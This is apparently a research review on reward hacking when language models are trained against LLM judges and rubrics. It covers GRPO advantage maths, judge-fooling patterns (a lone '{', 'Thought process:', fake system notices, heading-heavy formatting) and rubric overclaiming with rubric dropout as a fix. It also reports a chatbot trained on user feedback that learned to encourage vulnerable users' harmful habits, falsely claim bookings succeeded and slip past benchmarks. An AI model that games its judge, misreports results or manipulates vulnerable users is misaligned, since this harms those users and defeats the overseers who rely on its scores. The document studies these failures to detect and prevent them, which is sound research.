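Suppose the judge accepts k of the eight answers to a problem. Accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, so the average reward equals the accepted share, q = k/8. An accepted answer is 1 − q above the average and a rejected one is q below it. The squares of these differences add up to

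k(1 − q)² + (8 − k)q² = 8q(1 − q)

The training code, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, leaves the standard deviation to the software library PyTorch, which by default divides this sum by one less than the number of answers, here 7. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of an accepted answer is

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts one answer, q is 0.125 and that answer's advantage is √6.125, or about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 0.75 and each accepted answer's advantage is √0.29, or about 0.54. A rejected answer has an advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))).

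| Answers accepted out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | no rejected answers |

Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so an accepted "{" may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward. If each of the seven other answers has a 16.6 per cent chance of being right, all seven are wrong about 28 per cent of the time. On an easy problem, several correct answers usually earn rewards too, so the "{" is reinforced less. If all seven others are correct, it is not reinforced at all, because a group with equal rewards produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the update from a whole group is largest when the judge accepts half the answers. A group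 with one accepted answer therefore directs all of its upward push to that answer, although its total update is not unusually large.

In the first ten steps, the three judges that the policy could exploit accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of answers to easy ones. At these rates, an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

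The judge rejects more answers on hard problems, which widens the gap. For example, a pattern that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time has an average advantage of about +0.9 on the hard problems, where it accepts 21 per cent of all answers, and about −0.06 on the easy ones, where it accepts 64 per cent. Training therefore reinforces the pattern on hard problems and weakly discourages it on easy ones, although the judge makes the same mistake on both. When Lyu and colleagues added this effect to exposure, the resulting score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99 per cent of the time.

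Changing the algorithm would reduce the gap without closing it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving out the division by the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, an accepted answer would get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones, still a twofold difference.

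Difficulty may not explain the whole result, because the problems came from two public collections and the pools drew on them in different proportions. The gap in acceptance rates also appears within one of the collections, but the researchers did not repeat the training on problems from a single collection.

### What a test of easy problems would miss

A developer might test a judge in a short training run on easy problems before using it on harder ones. With the four main judges, all 12 of these runs would have been clean. On hard problems, the same judges and starting policies led to exploitation in 7 of 12 runs.

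A finished policy could pass an easy test for the same reason. If its training set mixed easy and hard problems, the advantages above would favour solving the easy ones and exploiting the judge on the hard ones. If the policy exploited the judge on half of the hard problems and none of the easy ones, a test of five hard problems would expose the exploit 97 per cent of the time, as long as something other than the training judge checked the answers. A test of fifty easy problems would never expose it.

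Lyu and colleagues did not train on such a mixture, and they tested each policy only on problems from its own pool. An exploit learned on hard problems might also spread to easy ones through shared parameters, and a test on easy problems would then reveal it.

Tests of finished models show more exploitation on harder tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks in a standard and a harder version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated on 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of the harder ones. Either increase could be due to chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same trend for most models as puzzles such as Wordle became harder. Neither study trained a policy against an LLM judge, and Thaman offers a different explanation, that a shortcut becomes more attractive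 when the honest solution takes more work.

Difficulty also depends on the model. The hard problems in this experiment were those that this model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a stronger model would find many of them easy. A developer who wants hard test prompts therefore has to select them by the model's own success rate, and should include problems that the model never solves. Lyu and colleagues left these out of both pools, although an accepted exploit on such a problem would usually be the only rewarded answer in its group.

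### Seeded patterns and small models

The experiment's greatest weakness is that the researchers seeded the policy with the exploits. None of the three control runs showed any exploitation in 300 steps. In another run without seeding, the policy produced a known pattern only five times in 76,800 answers. Even if a judge had accepted every pattern, the original model's exposure would have been below 0.03. Extending the researchers' timing formula to exposure that low suggests that exploitation would take around 10,000 steps, though this is a very rough extrapolation. The experiment therefore shows which exploit dominates once a policy already produces several, but reveals little about how a policy starts producing them. The collapses reported by Zhao and by Huang and their colleagues happened without seeding, and at least the second involved a larger policy.

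Lyu and colleagues reply with six further runs, for which they seeded only two patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. They point to earlier work in which about 1 per cent of such examples was enough to make reward hacking reappear during reinforcement learning. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern while either the false-positive rate or the policy's starting rate favoured the other, and recorded their predictions before training. Each pair had two runs, all on hard problems:

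| Judge | Seeded pattern | Policy's starting rate | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | In both runs |
| | Claim of proof | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | In neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | In both runs |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | In neither |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | In both runs |
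| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | In neither |

Exposure identified the first exploit in all six later runs, and each exploit began within the predicted range of steps, though always earlier than the central estimate. These runs matter more than their number suggests because each had its own starting policy. The 12 main runs with exploitation shared only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations.

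The researchers also simulated a repair by blocking one pattern with a fixed rule in four runs. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of them. When they blocked the previously dominant pattern, another replaced it after only 10 or 20 steps.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where the first exploit had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Once the first exploit makes up most of each group, the group's average reward approaches the judge's acceptance rate for that exploit, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. A test designed around the predicted exploit could therefore miss the one that the finished policy uses.

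The other limits are harder to answer. All the evidence comes from one small policy, although one of the seven judges had 35 billion parameters and accepted "{" on 85 per cent of problems. The patterns were also known in advance. Huang and colleagues tried 13 patterns on Qwen2.5-72B and fooled it only 1.2 per cent of the time on average. The same model accepted "Thought process:" on about two thirds of the questions in two of the test sets used by Zhao and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts and questions, but a judge that resists one list of patterns can clearly still be fooled by another. Finding unlisted patterns takes an automated search for errors in the reward.

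### A judge that preferred headings and bullet points

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that no one had deliberately introduced, in a project on teaching models when to decline to answer. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards, and 15 of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other run, the small model Qwen3-4B trained only on trivia-style questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers. Around step 400, Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA, a factual test not used in training, began to climb from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

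The questions were new to the model, but GPT-4o was again the judge. Su checked a fixed sample of 150 answers from the end of training by looking for the reference answer in the text. GPT-4o had accepted 31.3 per cent of them, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, the score barely changed, so its mistakes were consistent. When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, their score rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent.

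Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and saw no reward hacking in many later runs. Because the judge had changed, those runs do not show how often training with the original would have produced the same exploit. Su now uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a model that exploits its mistakes could again appear to improve unless someone also checks the answers against the references.

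## Medical and science models that exploit their rubrics outside the training data

Su could expose the formatting exploit because trivia questions have reference answers. A question about why a foot turns red after surgery has no single reference answer, so developers often train on such questions with a rubric and an LLM judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models this way and tested them throughout training with a second, stronger judge on prompts from outside the training data. The training judge's scores kept rising after the stronger judge's scores had begun to fall.

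### Points for exact phrases

The training prompts and rubrics came from a public dataset of about 110,000 questions described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote most of the criteria by drafting them from reference answers, merging the drafts, and then comparing pairs of very good answers to find stricter criteria that would distinguish those answers.

In one example, a patient asks why their foot turns red when it is on the floor after ankle surgery. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. An answer earns 10 points for explaining that gravity and changes in circulation probably cause the redness, and 9 for distinguishing harmless redness from signs of a serious problem. It also earns 10 for defining the exact phrase "dependent rubor", 8 for a closing disclaimer with the words "I am an AI assistant", and 9 for a numbered list of warnings with bold headings.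 Five criteria prescribe exact wording or layout, and together they are worth 42 points. None of the 30 criteria penalises a long answer.

The reward is the share of these points that the judge awards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified almost 13,000 criteria from such rubrics. About 90 per cent of the weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

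### Two judges and one set of answers

Yang and colleagues trained separate Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, at sizes of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. A small model, gpt-4o-mini, graded the training answers, and its score served as the proxy. The gold score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was too expensive to grade every training answer because it costs at least 20 times as much per token. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the same answers to a set of test prompts, using the test set's own rubrics.

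The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with physician-written rubrics. None of its prompts were in the training data. The science test used 368 questions from *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark with rubrics that a language model generated from survey articles. RubricHub also takes some of its questions from ResearchQA, so Yang and colleagues excluded 335 test questions that appeared in training. The science test's questions and rubrics were therefore new, but the questions came from a source also used in training.

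In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The gold score then fell, averaging 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. Over the same steps, the training reward, which is gpt-4o-mini's score on the training prompts, averaged 98.0 per cent.

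The gold score fell much more steeply in the science run, dropping almost 22 points from 67.5 per cent near step 200 to about 46 per cent at step 600. The training reward still averaged 94.8 per cent late in the run.

The medical gold score falls only slightly from its peak, and luck probably inflated that peak because it is the highest of about 30 measurements. The widening gap between the two judges' scores is stronger evidence because both graded the same answers.

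### Credit for missing content

Yang and colleagues call it an overclaim when the training judge marks a criterion as met and the gold judge rejects it. One rubric they print is for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One of its criteria requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors that link skeletal growth to the risk. It would be an overclaim if an answer listed body parts without explaining how they change with age, and gpt-4o-mini accepted the list but Claude rejected it.

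Late in training, the models' answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. At step 600 of the medical run, gpt-4o-mini accepted 87.7 per cent of the criteria for desirable content, and Claude accepted 48.7 per cent. Overclaims, where only gpt-4o-mini accepted a criterion, made up 41.5 per cent of these criteria. Only 2.5 per cent had the opposite error, where Claude alone accepted the criterion.

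Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 similar errors from their own training runs into three groups of roughly equal size: the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, inferred content that the answer never stated, or accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific claim. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a more blatant version, in which answers increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric but lacked the requested derivation or explanation.

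A developer watching only the training reward would have concluded that the medical model was almost perfect, and testing a few training prompts with the same judge would have confirmed that. Even scores on HealthBench-Hard would have risen steadily if gpt-4o-mini had been the only grader.

A stronger grader can expose the problem even on prompts like those used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a medical model with gpt-4o-mini as the grader, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade its answers to 300 unused prompts from the same source as the training data. Of the criteria that gpt-4o-mini had newly begun to credit at each checkpoint, the share that all three stronger graders rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With about 30 criteria per prompt, even ten prompts would give a developer about 300 judgements to compare.

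### Changing the rubric at every step

Rubric dropout makes it harder for a model to rely on any one criterion. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the training code removes a random share of the criteria, for example half, but always keeps at least three.
2. It scores all 16 answers on the remaining criteria, so that they stay comparable.
3. GRPO updates the model as usual, and the next step uses a new random selection.

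Tests always use the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, which still grades all the criteria at once.

Dropout makes the reward for exploiting a single criterion noisier, but doesn't lower its average relative to reward earned across many criteria. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one by meeting a single 10-point criterion and the other by meeting ten 1-point criteria. If the code drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both answers have an average lead of 5 points. But the first answer's lead is always either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of tricks aimed at single criteria, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

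The results for the largest model were as follows, with "late" meaning the average over steps 400 to 600 and all values in per cent:

| Test | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Late overclaims | Late training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
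| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout lowered training reward by at most 0.4 points in these runs. It reduced the decline in gold scores but did not prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science model's gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. In the medical run, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower late gold score than dropping none. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that such methods do not repair defects in the rubric itself.

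The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model. With half the criteria dropped, its late gold score was 26.2 per cent in one run and 23.1 per cent in the other, compared with 23.2 per cent without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are about twice the difference between those two runs. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, independently tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model with a different training judge and found late gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Together, the two studies suggest a real but modest benefit.

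Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If two criteria both reward an explanation of ligament laxity, dropping each independently with probability one half removes both a quarter of the time, while dropping them as a block removes both half the time. Dropping blocks raised late gold scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in the main comparison. But the largest gain came from the medical setting that was repeated, and in the other pair of runs there, dropping blocks did 1.1 points worse.

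### Exploitation or lost skill

The experiment shows exploitation, but it can't determine how much of the gold score's decline exploitation caused. Neither lost skill alone nor a fixed bias in either judge would explain why gpt-4o-mini's scores on the test answers kept rising, so the models had clearly learned to get higher scores from the training judge. But long training on one kind of prompt can also erode the skills that other prompts require, even if the reward is perfect. A model could lose the ability to explain something and also learn a layout that hides the loss from a weak judge. In the science run, every late answer also reached the length limit, so some may have lost points because they broke off early.

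Yang and colleagues do not report gold scores on the training prompts, which would help show whether unfamiliar questions caused the decline. They mention that all 703 ResearchQA questions, including the 335 from training, showed the same trends as the 368 new ones, only slightly weaker. If the gold score had fallen only on new questions, the decline across the full set would have been about 11 points instead of 22. This suggests that unfamiliar questions were not the main cause.

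Mahmoud and colleagues provide a better comparison because they trained two medical models that differed only in the training judge. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 29.3 per cent and fell to 27.7 per cent. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it reached 31.9 per cent and ended at 31.6 per cent. If long training on medical rubrics had eroded general skill, both models should have declined. However, they did only one run with each judge.

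*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the two explanations more directly by keeping the questions and the grader the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded a 4-billion-parameter model's answers to HealthBench questions against two sets of criteria. After the model trained on medical rubrics, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 per cent on detailed criteria specific to each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 per cent on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right for the user. The model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria.

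The model's score on medical exam questions fell only from 65.2 to 62.6 per cent. A model that imitated RubricHub's example answers fell further on the exam, to 59.5 per cent, but reached 66.3 per cent on the physician criteria. When the researchers changed the reward to group the same criteria and give credit only for complete groups, the score on the physician criteria recovered about a third of its loss. This is strong evidence that the model was exploiting the rubric, at least in this medical setting.

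Exploitation can also appear on the training prompts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task whose rules were written as code, so an exact checker could score every training answer. Training on a flawed proxy gave lower true rewards than training on the exact reward in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most.

### Choosing the prompts and the second grader

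Prompts from another source, with independently written rubrics, can reveal improvements that depend on the wording and patterns of the training rubrics. The second judge must not contribute to the training reward, and it should preferably come from a different model family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's family measured a smaller loss than DeepSeek did. Even an unrelated judge can share a weakness with the training judge, as in the earlier experiment where one refusal trick fooled both the training judge and the gold judge.

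A stronger judge can still miss a fault that the rubric does not mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their untrained medical model with the one trained against gpt-oss-120b. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent without it, mainly because the trained model's answers were longer, less relevant and less accurate. A developer should have the second grader judge some answers without the rubric.

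The test also needs results from several checkpoints, starting with the untrained model. In the medical run, the gap between the judges was already 29 points before it widened, so a large gap at the end would not alone have shown that training caused it. The test must also include enough prompts to detect small changes. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than the entire medical decline.

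The choice of judges can change the result a lot. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the gold score of the 4-billion-parameter science model fell from a peak of 63.2 per cent to a late average of 41.6 per cent. Xia and colleagues trained a model of the same size without dropout, used GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge and followed ResearchQA's recommended grading. Their score fell only from a peak of 80.0 per cent to a late average of 79.6 per cent. The better training judge may have prevented the exploit, or the standard grading may have missed it. Grading the second study's saved answers with Claude would help determine which.

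## A chatbot that manipulates only the 2 percent of simulated users who reward it

The exploits described so far depended on the task, such as how hard a problem was or what a rubric rewarded, but an exploit can also depend on the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, 2 per cent of whom rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. This was an early demonstration with a small model, but standard benchmarks did not detect the behaviour.

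### Training on simulated ratings

User feedback appeals to developers because it is free and reflects what customers like. But users normally rate one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for training on these single ratings. It makes answers labelled good more probable and answers labelled bad less probable.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. Williams and colleagues trained it in repeated rounds:

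1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose backgrounds and opening messages another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in advance.
2. A language model takes each user's point of view and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO updates the chatbot on these labels, and the next round begins.

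The rater was an LLM judge with instructions about what a particular user wanted, so the chatbot was training against a learned reward. In three of the four settings, the judge was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
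| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree, however extreme the view |

In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

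### Two kinds of user

Many people who seek help would rather hear a hard truth than approval of a habit they want to break. In the therapy setting only, Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into a vulnerable group and a larger group that rewarded good advice.

The chatbot received background notes on each user, as if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The rater's instructions also differed between the two groups. They described vulnerable users who spent too much as wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and the others as wanting advice against it.

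Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while continuing to treat the other 98 per cent properly. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would fade with an even smaller group. They also tested one trained chatbot on two users who differed only in their character traits, and it gave them opposite advice.

### Why targeting earns the highest reward

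Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and good advice a 3, while the others give encouragement a 2 and good advice an 8. These ratings are invented, but they show how the policies compare when 2 per cent of users are vulnerable:

| Policy | Vulnerable users' rating | Other users' rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
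| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would greatly lower the average rating, so training strongly discourages it. Targeting gives each group the answer it rates highest, so no other policy can achieve a higher average. This is true however rare vulnerable users are, because the background notes are part of the prompt. Targeting raises the average by only 0.12 points, which a developer could easily mistake for a slight general improvement.

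The size of the group does matter if the chatbot cannot identify vulnerable users with certainty. In this example, encouragement gains 6 points with a vulnerable user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it raises the expected score only when the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users for encouragement to raise the expected score. If half are vulnerable, any cue that is more common among them is enough.

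The researchers' labelling method may also have helped the chatbot learn from so few users. Their published algorithm ranks all conversations together and labels 6.25 per cent of them as bad. If vulnerable users gave good advice the lowest ratings, they could account for almost a third of those labels despite being only 2 per cent of users.

The chatbot can also learn to identify vulnerable users by cues other than an obvious weakness. In further experiments, half the users were vulnerable and the researchers changed how the chatbot could identify them. In one version, the only difference was that the notes associated vulnerable users with red and the others with blue, for example through a red armband or a blue whistle. The chatbot learned this cue faster than it had learned to look for gullible users. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to find out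 through conversation which users were vulnerable. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20 per cent of those with others. Because half the users were vulnerable, these experiments do not show that a weak cue would be enough if only 2 per cent were.

### Benchmarks without vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on one benchmark for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. The first sycophancy benchmark used 1,070 quiz questions in four versions each, some of which included the user's guess. The second asked for feedback on 210 poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, in five versions each. The toxicity benchmark had 400 unfinished sentences, and the chatbot completed each one 25 times.

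Even chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the starting model. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no differently from the starting model.

A small random sample of users could also miss the problem by chance. A sample of 100 users from the training population would have a 13 percent chance of including no vulnerable users, and a sample of 150 would have a less than 5 percent chance. The benchmarks were built without vulnerable users, so making them larger would not have revealed the problem.

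A tester also has to look at individual answers. A sample of 100 users includes two vulnerable ones on average, and two harmful answers would barely change the average score. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against relying on population-wide statistics and recommend inspecting suspicious answers to prompts from the training distribution.

The chatbot's reasoning is not a reliable safeguard either. The researchers asked a chatbot trained with simulated users, 10 percent of them vulnerable, to write down its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, even when the notes about the user ruled this out. The same chatbot rejected drug use when asked about it without any notes, but recommended the drug when the researchers added two short traits describing a dependent user.

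### Safety data and filtering

Developers who train on user feedback would probably add safety training, so Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the benchmark scores, which made the chatbot look safer even though it remained about as harmful to the users it had learned to exploit.

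A likely reason is that the safety examples resembled the benchmarks more than the therapy conversations. Training on them taught the chatbot to behave well on similar prompts, but could affect how it treated vulnerable therapy users only through shared parameters.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

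In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to book, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed the openly harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones could still make the chatbot consistently harmful.

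Testers could use a similar judge after training. It would catch open encouragement of a harmful habit, but might miss subtle steering of users. Testers would also need prompts like those used in training, which outside testers usually do not have.

### Would real users give such feedback?

No real person rated these conversations, and parts of the simulation are clearly artificial. The booking tool always fails, and users in the advice setting who take the risk have a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. They decided against an experiment with real users because it would have been expensive and could have raised ethical problems.

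The researchers' main reply is that most people need not behave like the simulated users. If 2 per cent is enough, it matters only whether some small group rewards harmful answers. People may reward such answers because they want approval, the harm comes later, or they cannot see what the chatbot did. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who rated them.

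*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real users. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

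This supports the assumption that some users reward harmful answers, but it does not show that training on their ratings would produce a chatbot that targets them. Real ratings are also much sparser than simulated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot partly on a model of users' heart reactions, though only about 0.1 per cent of messages had received a heart. The most strongly optimised version learned to say goodbye too often, especially when the user's message was unclear, but the researchers report no targeted manipulation.

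The real figures also suggest that a small test would miss vulnerable users more often than in the simulation. If one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 72 per cent chance of including none. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 900 conversations. A sample targeted at higher-risk topics would be more efficient. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential for distortion in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

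### Misbehaviour that returns with the training context

Later work found that other common remedies can also hide a problem from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on bad examples, such as code with deliberate security flaws. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice or praising Nazis. The models learned by imitating examples (supervised fine-tuning), so they had no learned reward to exploit. But the experiments are relevant because they compare the same model on ordinary prompts and on prompts that resemble its training data.

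The researchers tested three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. They then asked the models open questions, such as how to make money quickly. For models trained on insecure code, they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, or wrapped the question in a request for teaching material. For models trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, they gave the questions a maritime theme.

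| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to standard prompts | Misaligned answers to training-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Almost 0% | 0.41% |
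| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Almost 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless data hid the most misbehaviour in these comparisons. Training on harmless data afterwards reduced misbehaviour much more, to 0.41 per cent even with the coding instruction. At that rate, a test of 100 such answers would still find no misbehaviour about two thirds of the time.

An inoculation prompt is an instruction added during training that makes bad behaviour seem acceptable by accounting for it, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from a dataset with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it later gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same formatting as those examples. With inoculation, it did so almost every time the instruction was present and almost never when it was absent.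 Some other instructions also triggered the persona, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general behaviour and its behaviour in particular contexts, and that the remedies mainly correct the general change. They found smaller effects when models learned from their own answers or when the training data included reasoning, both of which are common in reinforcement learning. They did not test reinforcement learning, but they cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training environments. Safety training eliminated the models' misbehaviour in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where they acted as agents.

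### Varying the user and reusing the training prompts

Researchers can test for targeting by keeping the request the same and changing one fact about the user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, with 15 models acting as customer service assistants. They wrote 540 scenarios with two options each, recorded which option a model recommended, and then gave the model a hidden instruction to promote the other one. Any manipulation came from the instruction, so these experiments do not show what the models had learned from a reward, but the same comparison would work for a trained policy.

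Each customer message came in two versions. In one the customer might say that money was extremely tight, and in the other that money was not an issue. The researchers measured how often a model used this information as a reason to take the promoted option. Their measure of targeting was

(rate with the hidden goal − rate without it, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the others)

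The subtraction removes the effect of ordinary sales talk, which both groups receive. With an openly worded instruction, the nine open models exploited money worries 10.4 percentage points more than the matching statement of financial comfort, and they exploited distress 6.7 points more than calm. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these two vulnerabilities.

The results depended heavily on which fact about the customer changed. The open models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, so a test that varied only the customer's knowledge would have missed the targeting. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money worries less often than financially comfortable ones, so the direction of the effect can also differ between models.

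The grader also needs information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate health and financial advice from three leading models on a seven-point safety scale. Without information about the user, o3 rated the answers about 5, or "safe". With information showing that the user was highly vulnerable, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The researchers did not check these ratings against human experts, and they consider the direction of the difference more reliable than its size.

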